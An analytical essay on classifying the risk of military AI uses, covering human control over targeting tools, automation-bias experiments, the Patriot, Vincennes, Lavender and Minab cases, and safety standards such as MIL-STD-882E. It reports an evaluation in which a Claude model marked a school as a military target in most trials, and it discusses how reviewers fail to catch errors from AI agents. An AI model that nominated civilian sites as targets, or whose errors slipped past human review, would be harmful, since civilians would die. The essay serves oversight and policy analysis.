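The evidence about what causes civilian harm is fairly good. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* examined over 2,000 cases from 20 years of operations and found that each involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. The evidence that AI would block those pathways is much weaker. Lewis and Ilachinski match known causes to plausible tools but do not measure how many people the tools would save. Australian forces have taken a first step by testing symbol recognition in field experiments.

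Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including children. The Americans had mistaken an aid worker for a suicide bomber. An alert about people near the car might have made the crew pause. A record of ordinary civilian places might also have raised doubts, because the car had stopped at the office of a humanitarian organisation. But Marguiles notes the Air Force inspector general's finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. Software analysing the same poor video might have missed the civilians too.

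A tool that only adds a warning compares well with having no AI. A false alarm delays an attack, and a missed civilian leaves the crew no worse off than before, unless the crew has stopped checking for civilians itself. The larger problem is that Lewis and Ilachinski do not see armed forces acquiring tools to protect civilians. A ministry should therefore not give a target nomination tool a lower class because of what a separate protective tool might do, especially if the protective tool has not been acquired.

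### When waiting is a risk

Approving a tool too slowly can also do harm. On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on systems that detect or stop drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials who review requests for these systems must treat delays as operational risks. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If a request gets no answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

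Hegseth then issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November. The correction was minor and mainly changed which lawyer receives completed legal reviews. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

The memorandum covers counter-drone systems whether or not they use AI, but its reasoning also applies to AI. Suppose a safety review takes three months and has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause an accident with 100 units of harm. The review then prevents 2 units of expected harm. Suppose the base also expects one drone attack every ten years, each attack would cause 100 units of harm, and the system would stop half of them. Three months without the system then adds 0.025 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.25 units of expected harm, which is less than the 2 units the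 review prevents, so the base should wait. If the base expects an attack every year, waiting adds 12.5 units, and it should use the system while the review continues.

The memorandum similarly directs officials to grant interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the policy does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety. The policy also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged.

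Even so, the paperwork favours approval. An official who refuses has to explain the decision in writing and may have to defend it to superiors, while the release mentions no written explanation for approving. A more balanced rule would require a written estimate of both risks for either decision.

The ban on repeating safety reviews applies when the system, configuration and use case are the same, unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time with little danger if officials count the location as part of the use case, because a jammer that is safe at a remote desert base might disrupt aircraft near a busy airport.

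### Losing the old method

Comparing an AI tool with people doing the same task is of little use once those people have left. Suppose a service receives 1,000 urgent recordings a day and has 40 linguists, who can each listen to 20. It buys a translation tool and keeps only four linguists. If the tool then fails for ten days, 9,200 recordings will go unheard, compared with 2,000 if the service had kept all 40 linguists. Rebuilding the team could take years, because new linguists have to learn the language and then the job.

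A service can lose its ability to do the task without AI even if it keeps all its staff. If having the tool leads it to collect 5,000 recordings a day, the same 40 linguists can cover only 16% of them. Skills also fade when nobody uses them. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks.

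A use should move to a higher risk class when the service loses the staff who could do the task without AI. An outage then does more harm because the work stops, instead of being done more slowly by people. Errors also become harder to catch while the tool is running. With a translation tool, for example, the linguists who left were the ones who could have recognised a bad translation. Officials may keep using a tool they distrust because they have no other way to do the task. The service also can no longer measure how well its own staff would do, so the next comparison is guesswork.

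The comparison with doing the task without AI does not apply in the same way to every use. A missile interceptor has no human gunner to fall back on, so the useful backup is a second gun or a decoy. A tool that does something nobody did before replaces no earlier method, although people may come to depend on it.

For the rest, a ministry could have each office work without the tool for a few days every year. If the staff can no longer handle the urgent cases to the required standard, the use should move up a class until they can.

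## Human control: what it requires and how it fails

Staff who have kept their skills can take over when a tool stops working, but stepping in while it still seems to work is harder because somebody first has to notice the error. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

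The definition covers outcomes as well as operation, so a screen that shows the software running normally is not enough. But it doesn't specify who does the monitoring, how quickly, or with what evidence. Someone who reads the log the next morning may still be able to correct a maintenance forecast, but can't undo an air strike.

### Five conditions

To correct an error before it does harm, a person needs:

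1. information about the case that does not come from the machine;
2. enough time to use it;
3. the competence to judge whether the output is right;
4. the authority to refuse;
5. a means to stop the action or undo its effect.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish present a similar list from a NATO research team, which treats each item as a matter of degree. They also discuss "nominal human control", where a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. Any of the five conditions can be missing while a person remains formally in the loop.

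| Condition | How it can be missing | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The reviewer sees only the tool's own summary | Ask what else the reviewer opened |
| Time | Outputs arrive faster than anyone can check them | Divide staff hours by the number of decisions |
| Competence | The reviewer cannot read the language or the image | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
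| Authority | Refusing brings trouble and approving does not | Look at what happened after past refusals |
| Means to stop or undo | The order has already gone out, or the radio link is down | Time a cancellation during an exercise |

Meeting four of the five requirements may not help. An analyst with a whole day for review gains little from that time if the only evidence is a summary that the targeting tool wrote. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) likewise argues that a formal veto does not by itself give a person meaningful control.

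Competence is difficult to establish because machines and people make different mistakes. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model whose prompt stated that a surgeon was a boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because its training data contained many versions of a riddle with that answer. An officer who has spent years checking human analysts expects mistakes in difficult cases and may not think to check an easy one.

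Operators' knowledge of a tool can also go out of date. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a model trained on forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways operators cannot detect.

The authority to refuse a strike can exist only on paper. Suppose a captain may refuse any target nomination but has to justify each refusal to a colonel who wants more strikes, while approving takes one click. After a few of these conversations, the captain will probably refuse only the obvious mistakes. A low refusal rate doesn't prove this has happened, since the nominations may be good.

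Human control also requires that the right people be able to stop a system. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on. This protects a mission if a supplier changes its mind, but it also removes a possible way for someone outside the government to stop the system, so the government's own staff need a reliable way to do so.

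Boardman and McNeish give several reasons why people sometimes cannot supervise a system live, including jammed communications, attacks too fast for people to respond to, and more systems than the staff can watch. In those cases, people can exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and how the system may act and by setting conditions for it to abort. The officer who decides to switch on a missile interceptor therefore needs the information, time and competence to make that decision.

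### Eighteen minutes for a 45-minute check

Arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time. Suppose a tool nominates 80 targets a day and three reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. Their combined 24 hours allow 18 minutes for each nomination. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the office needs 60 reviewer-hours a day.

If *R* reviewers each work *h* hours a day and a full check takes *t* hours, they can fully check *Rh*/*t* nominations a day. Here that is 3 × 8 / 0.75 = 32. The office then has to decide what to do about the other 48. Suppose 5% of the nominations are wrong, a full check catches 90% of the wrong ones, and an 18-minute check catches half.

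| Policy | Nominations decided per day | Wrong targets approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 80 for 18 minutes | 80 | 2.0 |
| Check 32 fully and approve the other 48 unread | 80 | 2.6 |
| Check 32 fully and hold the other 48 | 32 | 0.2 |
| Hire five more reviewers and check all 80 fully | 80 | 0.4 |

A person approves every target under all four policies, yet the second policy lets through about 16 times as many wrong targets as the third. The third policy creates a backlog that grows by 48 targets a day, so it works only if the tool nominates fewer targets or the office discards some.

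Real campaigns can be much faster. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff choose targets. At 45 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. This indicates how many staff a thorough review would need, but it does not show that anyone skipped a check, because planners can do much of this work before a war starts.

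Armed forces also value such software because it lets them use fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that an American corps using Maven with only 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. The software may do most of those people's work just as well, but far fewer people are left who might notice that something is wrong.

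### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to examine how readily people follow AI advice.

Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or human analyst that was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so about 23% of the time.

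Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of people switching their answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know only a little about AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

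These differences are modest, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The figures therefore measure reliance on AI, and only part of that reliance is automation bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to recognise bad advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

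The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and civilians 45.1%, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That comparison is doubtful because the cadets' figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with their first answer, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds is not rejecting advice. The figure is a share of 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. That total should be about 524, since 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and four of the nine conditions included AI advice.

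The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A targeting screen that lets operators approve a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason for every change would create the same problem.

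### What the surveys cannot show about trained operators

Cadets are future officers, and none of these experiments observed experienced targeting staff at work. The cadets' better results may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but West Point also selects its students. The two surveys took place three years apart, and many people started using chatbots in between. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove what caused the difference.

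The cadets also took a median of only 12 minutes to finish the test and earned a tiny amount of course credit, whereas a reviewer may be tired after seven hours and have a commander waiting for an answer. Real operators may do better in other respects, because they know their equipment and will be held responsible for mistakes.

Two features of the study's design probably make automation bias look rarer than it would be in a targeting office. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, while a reviewer of nominations usually sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and users have less reason to check a tool that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

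The cadet study could not measure omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors are especially worrying with tools that filter intelligence.

### Patriot crews and the *Vincennes*

Operational cases show what happens under real pressure, but they lack a clear comparison group. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

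The facts of the Tornado case are fairly well established because Britain held an official inquiry. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have exposed the mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The inquiry noted that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

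The Patriot crew formally had the authority to hold fire, but it had very little time or independent information. The Patriot ran on conventional software, so this problem can occur without machine learning.

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching operators to distrust machines would therefore not be a general solution.

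### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used software to help find targets in Gaza, but how carefully people checked the results is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the tool that scores individuals. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review the 80 nominations in the earlier example in about 27 minutes.

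The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

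These accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers had only seconds, more staff or fewer nominations could have helped. If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, a reviewer with an hour might have approved the same targets, and the commanders would have had to change the rule. The army has not published logs that would show how long reviewers spent or what they looked at, so these accounts are hard to check, as are the allegations about Gospel.

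### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reports put the number of dead at between 157 and more than 170, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States was directly responsible, and that Washington has denied this.

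The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress called for its findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. The public knows about the findings only from people who spoke to journalists.

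Their accounts agree most clearly about the data. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that reviews of the building did not lead anyone to update the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

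The evidence about AI is weaker. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, apparently expecting it to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target.

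*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that none of this establishes that an AI system independently chose to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, a US senator said she had no reason to believe AI had any part in the targeting, but needed to know for a fact. Her doubt is hard to reconcile with Central Command's statement that AI helped its staff process information during the war.

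Public accounts leave it unclear whether the school was already on a target list before Maven processed it, how long the last reviewer had, and whether anyone used an optional vetting procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target.

Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. The error may well have begun there, since a planner without Maven could have used the same database entry. But if staff expected the software to detect old data, while its maker considered this somebody else's job, then perhaps nobody was checking. That would be an omission error, the kind the cadet experiment could not measure. If Maven's display simply repeated the entry, it would have provided no independent check on the database.

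Newer images might not have prevented the error either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a test in which Vals, an AI evaluation company, asked AI models to mark military targets on satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 that showed the wall. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69% of trials when told that the images were real. The scenario was simplified, and some prompts asked for up to three targets, which may have encouraged doubtful answers. Maven includes a Claude model, but the test doesn't show that any model Vals tested contributed to the strike. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged that the results were unacceptable.

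### When software takes many steps before anyone looks

In the aircraft experiments, people judged one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent may take many steps before a person judges the result, each based on the result of the one before. It might search several databases, select images, send a drone to take more, match a weapon to the target and write the file for approval. The Pentagon has announced a network of such agents for battle management and targeting. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief AI officer says the network will keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". How much that assurance covers depends on which steps count as targeting decisions.

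Small error rates add up over many steps. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from industrial inspection, in which software examines an object as 30 separate images and has a 95% chance of being right about each. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. With 99% accuracy it would still be 26%. Keeping it below 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one image in 585.

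The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors may not be. A later step may correct an earlier one, but an early mistake can also distort everything that follows. If the agent identifies the wrong building in step 3, the next 27 steps may produce a thorough file on that building, with current images and a suitable weapon. A reviewer who sees only the finished file may find it more convincing than a bare label, because all its parts agree.

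Checking every step would solve this, but at two minutes a step, 30 steps take an hour. Eighty files would therefore take 80 hours, and the three reviewers have only 24. It might be better to divide a 45-minute check into three 15-minute checks, one after every ten steps. A reviewer could then stop a mistake in step 3 before it affected more than seven later steps. The agent would have to wait for each check, which would remove some of the speed that made it attractive.

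Refusing the final proposal may also come too late to prevent every harm, because the agent may already have moved a drone away from a convoy that needed it or copied a false label into a shared database. Approval therefore has to come before any step that affects people outside the office or is hard to reverse. For the remaining steps, a ministry can restrict what the agent can do, for example by letting it read a database but not change it.

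Boardman and McNeish cite a critical review which found that live supervision alone is inadequate for newer AI approaches such as foundation models, on which many agents run. They recommend establishing control throughout a system's life, including reassessing it whenever somebody connects it to other systems. That is sensible, but it leaves open how well officers can supervise a long chain of steps under pressure. The aircraft experiments did not test this, because they ended after each piece of advice.

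### Design, training and teams

Defenders of these systems reply that people can regain control with better screens, training and teams. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make users examine an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that shows the original image and its date could therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software is 92% confident.

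Designers could also have reviewers give their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as the aircraft experiments did. But nobody in those experiments saw the machine's advice first, so the results don't show how much this order would help.

The evidence for training is encouraging but incomplete. Besides following bad advice less often, the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Horowitz and Kahn also found that knowledge of AI helped people who were unsure of their own ability. Among these people, those with the least AI background correctly decided whether to follow the AI around 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

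Stadelmann and colleagues go further and propose laboratories in which a military team and its own AI system would learn together. The team would learn the system's particular weaknesses, and information would flow in both directions. This could help with competence, but it is untested. Staff who move between units would also have to learn how a new system behaves.

Team structure matters because individual training cannot make up for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such an order isn't showing automation bias, so training against that bias would not help. Boardman and McNeish recommend clear lines of accountability and a culture in which people can report mistakes and loss of control. Staff could also divide the work so that one person reviews the nomination while another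 looks for evidence against it without seeing the tool's score.

None of these measures lengthens the reviewers' working day, though good design can shorten each check. If a better screen cuts each check from 45 minutes to 30, the three reviewers can properly check 48 nominations a day instead of 32, but 32 of the 80 would still not get a proper check.

A ministry can test such measures on its own reviewers by planting false nominations among the real ones, with safeguards so that nobody acts on the false ones. Reviewers should have their normal workload and not know which cases are false. If they catch 30 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%.

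## Combining the answers into a risk class

A reviewer who catches 75% of errors might be good enough for spare parts but not for air strikes. A ministry therefore has to combine its answers about control and harm. Engineers have long classified military software in a similar way. The US Department of Defense's 2012 standard on the safety of military equipment, *MIL-STD-882E*, sorts software by the worst accident it could contribute to and by how much it controls.

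### Severity and control in the US safety standard

For hardware, the standard combines severity with probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control, because past data cannot show how likely a single software function is to fail. This suits AI, since a new model has no accident record.

The standard has four severity categories, and a possible accident belongs in the worst one for which it meets at least one criterion. The criteria also include environmental damage.

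| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more working days | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost working day | Less than $100,000 |

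Control has five categories:

1. *Autonomous* software controls hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and intervene before an accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous* software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also includes software that only displays information, if an operator must act on it at once to prevent an accident.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant* software issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards back it up.
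4. *Influential* software supplies information that an operator uses, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident.
5. Software with *no safety impact* does none of these things.

Crossing severity with control gives a "software criticality index" from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
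| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigor", which is the minimum work that developers must do to check the software.

| Index | Required work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
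| 2 | The same, without the analysis of code | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role | Not a safety matter |

The standard states explicitly that this matrix is not a risk assessment. A low index number means that engineers have more work to do before they can judge the risk. Incomplete work does not automatically stop a project. The programme manager can either pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment, which would let the responsible authority accept the risk at the level in the last column.

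The second control category matters most for decision support. Suppose a screen warns that a missile has caught fire in its launcher, and a sailor has to flood the launcher at once. The software controls no hardware, but if the warning fails, people may die. The severity is catastrophic and the control category is 2, so the index is 1, the same as for software that operates the launcher by itself. Under the standard, having a person between the software and the hardware therefore makes little difference to the index when that person has time only to obey the screen. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position, but the harm came from acting on a false warning.

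The standard also ranks ways of reducing risk, with design changes that remove the hazard at the top and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment at the bottom. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the bottom group alone. An instruction to review target nominations carefully is a procedure, so it belongs to that group.

Assessors can still disagree about a category. A maintenance tool that might miss a failing engine could belong in category 3 if crews rely on it for critical decisions, or in category 4 if it only helps them plan their work. If a missed failure could kill someone, the index is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Departments may also use their own approved matrix. The U.S. Air Force does this at its AEDC test complex, where a "serious" software risk counts as "high". The same program could therefore be labeled differently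 after moving to another office.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The standard covers mishaps, which it defines as events resulting in *unintentional* death, injury, illness or damage. An automatic gun that fires at an airliner clearly causes a mishap. An error by a target nomination tool is harder to classify. If the tool mistakes a family's house for a command post and a bomb hits the house as planned, the family's deaths are unintentional even though the strike on the house was intended.

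If engineers regard the deaths as unintentional, the severity is catastrophic. Because a person has to approve the attack, the tool probably belongs in control category 3 if it has independent safeguards, which gives it an index of 2. If they regard the attack as intentional, there is no mishap, so the tool has no safety impact and its index is 5. Under this second reading, a tool that helps choose whom to kill requires no safety analysis. Neither reading classifies a surveillance watchlist well, because the severity table does not include years of unjustified surveillance.

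The Pentagon partly addressed this in September 2023 with an amendment that added a definition of civilian harm (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The definition covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations and, as far as practicable, effects on the services civilians depend on. Programmes now have to identify requirements for reducing civilian harm, alongside older ones on matters such as noise and pollution, so the standard covers more than accidents.

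But Hales's list of changes includes neither a new definition of a mishap nor a new severity table. The order behind the amendment gave three examples of useful weapon features: making a weapon safe, aborting an attack after launch, and adjusting the size of the explosion. An abort function could save the family if somebody discovered the mistake in time, but none of these features would help anyone discover it. The definition in Pentagon policy also excludes "mere inconveniences" from the wider effects on civilians, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

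Officials know the standard needs work. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a presentation on its revision, reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in it. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), written for an Army aviation safety office, says current safety requirements are "likely not adapted" to AI. The office planned to revise its criteria for both severity and software control.

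Mutuel recommends supplementing the older methods with system-theoretic process analysis, which can find dangers even when nothing has malfunctioned. Analysts first establish what each affected group could lose, and her example includes noncombatants. They then consider four ways in which a command could be unsafe. Applied to the approval of an air strike, these would be:

- giving the command is dangerous, because the building is a home;
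- withholding it is dangerous, because a rocket crew is about to fire;
- the timing is wrong, because a family arrived after the last check;
- the action lasts too long, because the attack continues after the fighters surrender.

The method works well for cases such as a bomb hitting the wrong house, because it applies whether or not anyone would call the event an accident. However, it identifies dangers without ranking them, so a ministry would still need another way to assign the risk class.

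### The five levels of Panwar and Shanahan

A scheme by two retired generals, R. S. Panwar of India and Jack Shanahan of the United States, covers intended attacks from the start. Panwar devised the original model, and officers, diplomats, lawyers and weapon designers from several countries refined it in unofficial talks. Shanahan's *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* explains that the scheme first separates weapons from decision support systems and then divides each group.

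| Level | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excessive-risk weapons | Weapons that most states think nobody should use or perhaps even develop | AI that replaces human judgement in launching a nuclear weapon |
| 2. High-risk weapons | Permitted weapons that need the strictest safeguards | A self-contained, fully autonomous lethal weapon |
| 3. Medium-risk weapons | Permitted weapons that need less strict safeguards | A purely defensive autonomous system |
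| 4. Critical decision support | Systems with a direct connection to warfighting | A model that plans attack options |
| 5. Non-critical decision support | Systems outside warfighting and its direct support | Personnel or finance software |

Assessors use further parameters to help place a weapon in one of the first three levels. They consider whether it is lethal, how autonomous it is, whether it can keep learning after deployment, and whether its purpose is mainly offensive or defensive. They also consider whether its effects are reversible, whether it is nuclear, and whether it works alone, through a network or in a swarm. For context, they look at urgency, the readiness of the technology and its users, and the consequences of not using the weapon.

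These parameters are sensible, but Shanahan lists them only for weapons, so decision-support tools are never assessed for whether their effects are lethal or irreversible. Target nomination therefore ranks at level 4, below a defensive missile interceptor at level 3, regardless of how many targets the tool nominates or how few people review them. Yet an interceptor that a crew switches on only in empty sea might never endanger a civilian, while a tool that nominates 80 targets a day for three overworked reviewers could lead them to approve several wrong ones every day.

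The ordering is easier to defend if every nomination is properly checked, because the gun fires by itself. Shanahan says only that tolerance for risk *might* be higher for critical decision support than for weapons that use physical force, and he also wants thorough testing at level 4. But a ministry that used the levels to assign its best reviewers could easily send them to the gun rather than to decision support.

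The bottom level, level 5, includes personnel systems, which count as posing negligible risk because they are not part of warfighting. Their errors are very unlikely to kill anybody, but a promotion tool that marks down officers who took parental leave could damage hundreds of careers before anyone noticed. The European Union's AI Act, which Shanahan calls a useful starting point, lists recruitment and promotion software as high-risk, although it exempts military systems. A domestic security service's watchlist might also fall into level 5, because it has no direct connection to warfighting. Predictive maintenance does not fit neatly into either of the last two levels, since it supports warfighting but is not directly connected to operations.

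Shanahan calls the hierarchy imperfect and hopes it will help states agree on a common vocabulary. It could do that better if it applied lethality, reversibility and the other parameters on both sides of the first division.

### Three tiers and a human benchmark

Molloy's *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in the US National Defense University journal *PRISM*, also puts weapons first but specifies how reliable the AI in each tier should be. Molloy distinguishes five kinds of project by their consequences: lethal autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, targeting information, safety-critical systems, privacy concerns and business processes. Weapons make up the first tier, and targeting information and safety-critical systems the second, which appears to leave privacy and business systems for the third.

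Each project also gets a score for five risks: technical failure, malicious or unintended use, bias in the data, unsuitable training conditions and excessive collection of data. For example, an algorithm trained in a simulator may fail in places the simulator didn't reproduce. An ethics committee would oversee the second tier's plans to reduce these risks.

The two schemes place the six uses as follows.

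| Use | Shanahan | Molloy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Level 4 or 5 | Tier 2 if a missed fault could cause a crash, otherwise tier 3 |
| Translation of intercepts | Level 4 if it supports operations, otherwise level 5 | Tier 2 if it produces targeting information, otherwise tier 3 |
| Surveillance watchlist | Level 5, unless it supports operations | Tier 3 |
| Attack options | Level 4 | Tier 2 |
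| Target nomination | Level 4 | Tier 2 |
| Missile interceptor | Level 3 | Tier 1, if a gun that shoots at missiles counts as lethal |

Molloy recommends that AI in the first tier perform 50–75% better than people before the military fully fields it, and AI in the second tier 10% better. The third tier has no human benchmark. He sets the first figure so high partly because the public forgives a mistake by a frightened soldier more readily than the same mistake by a machine, and a backlash against one weapon could stop other AI projects.

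For the second tier he draws on a RAND study of driverless cars. It found that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives in nearly all conditions than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. One weakness of the analogy is that people who share a road with driverless cars also benefit from safer roads, while people near an air strike usually don't benefit from the attacker's faster targeting.

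If "10% better" means 10% fewer errors and analysts get 10% of their targets wrong, the tool may get 9% wrong. An office that moves from 100 nominations a month to 300 would then make 27 errors a month instead of 10. Even with half the analysts' error rate, it would make 15. Only the strictest of Molloy's figures, a 75% improvement, would bring the total below 10, to 7.5.

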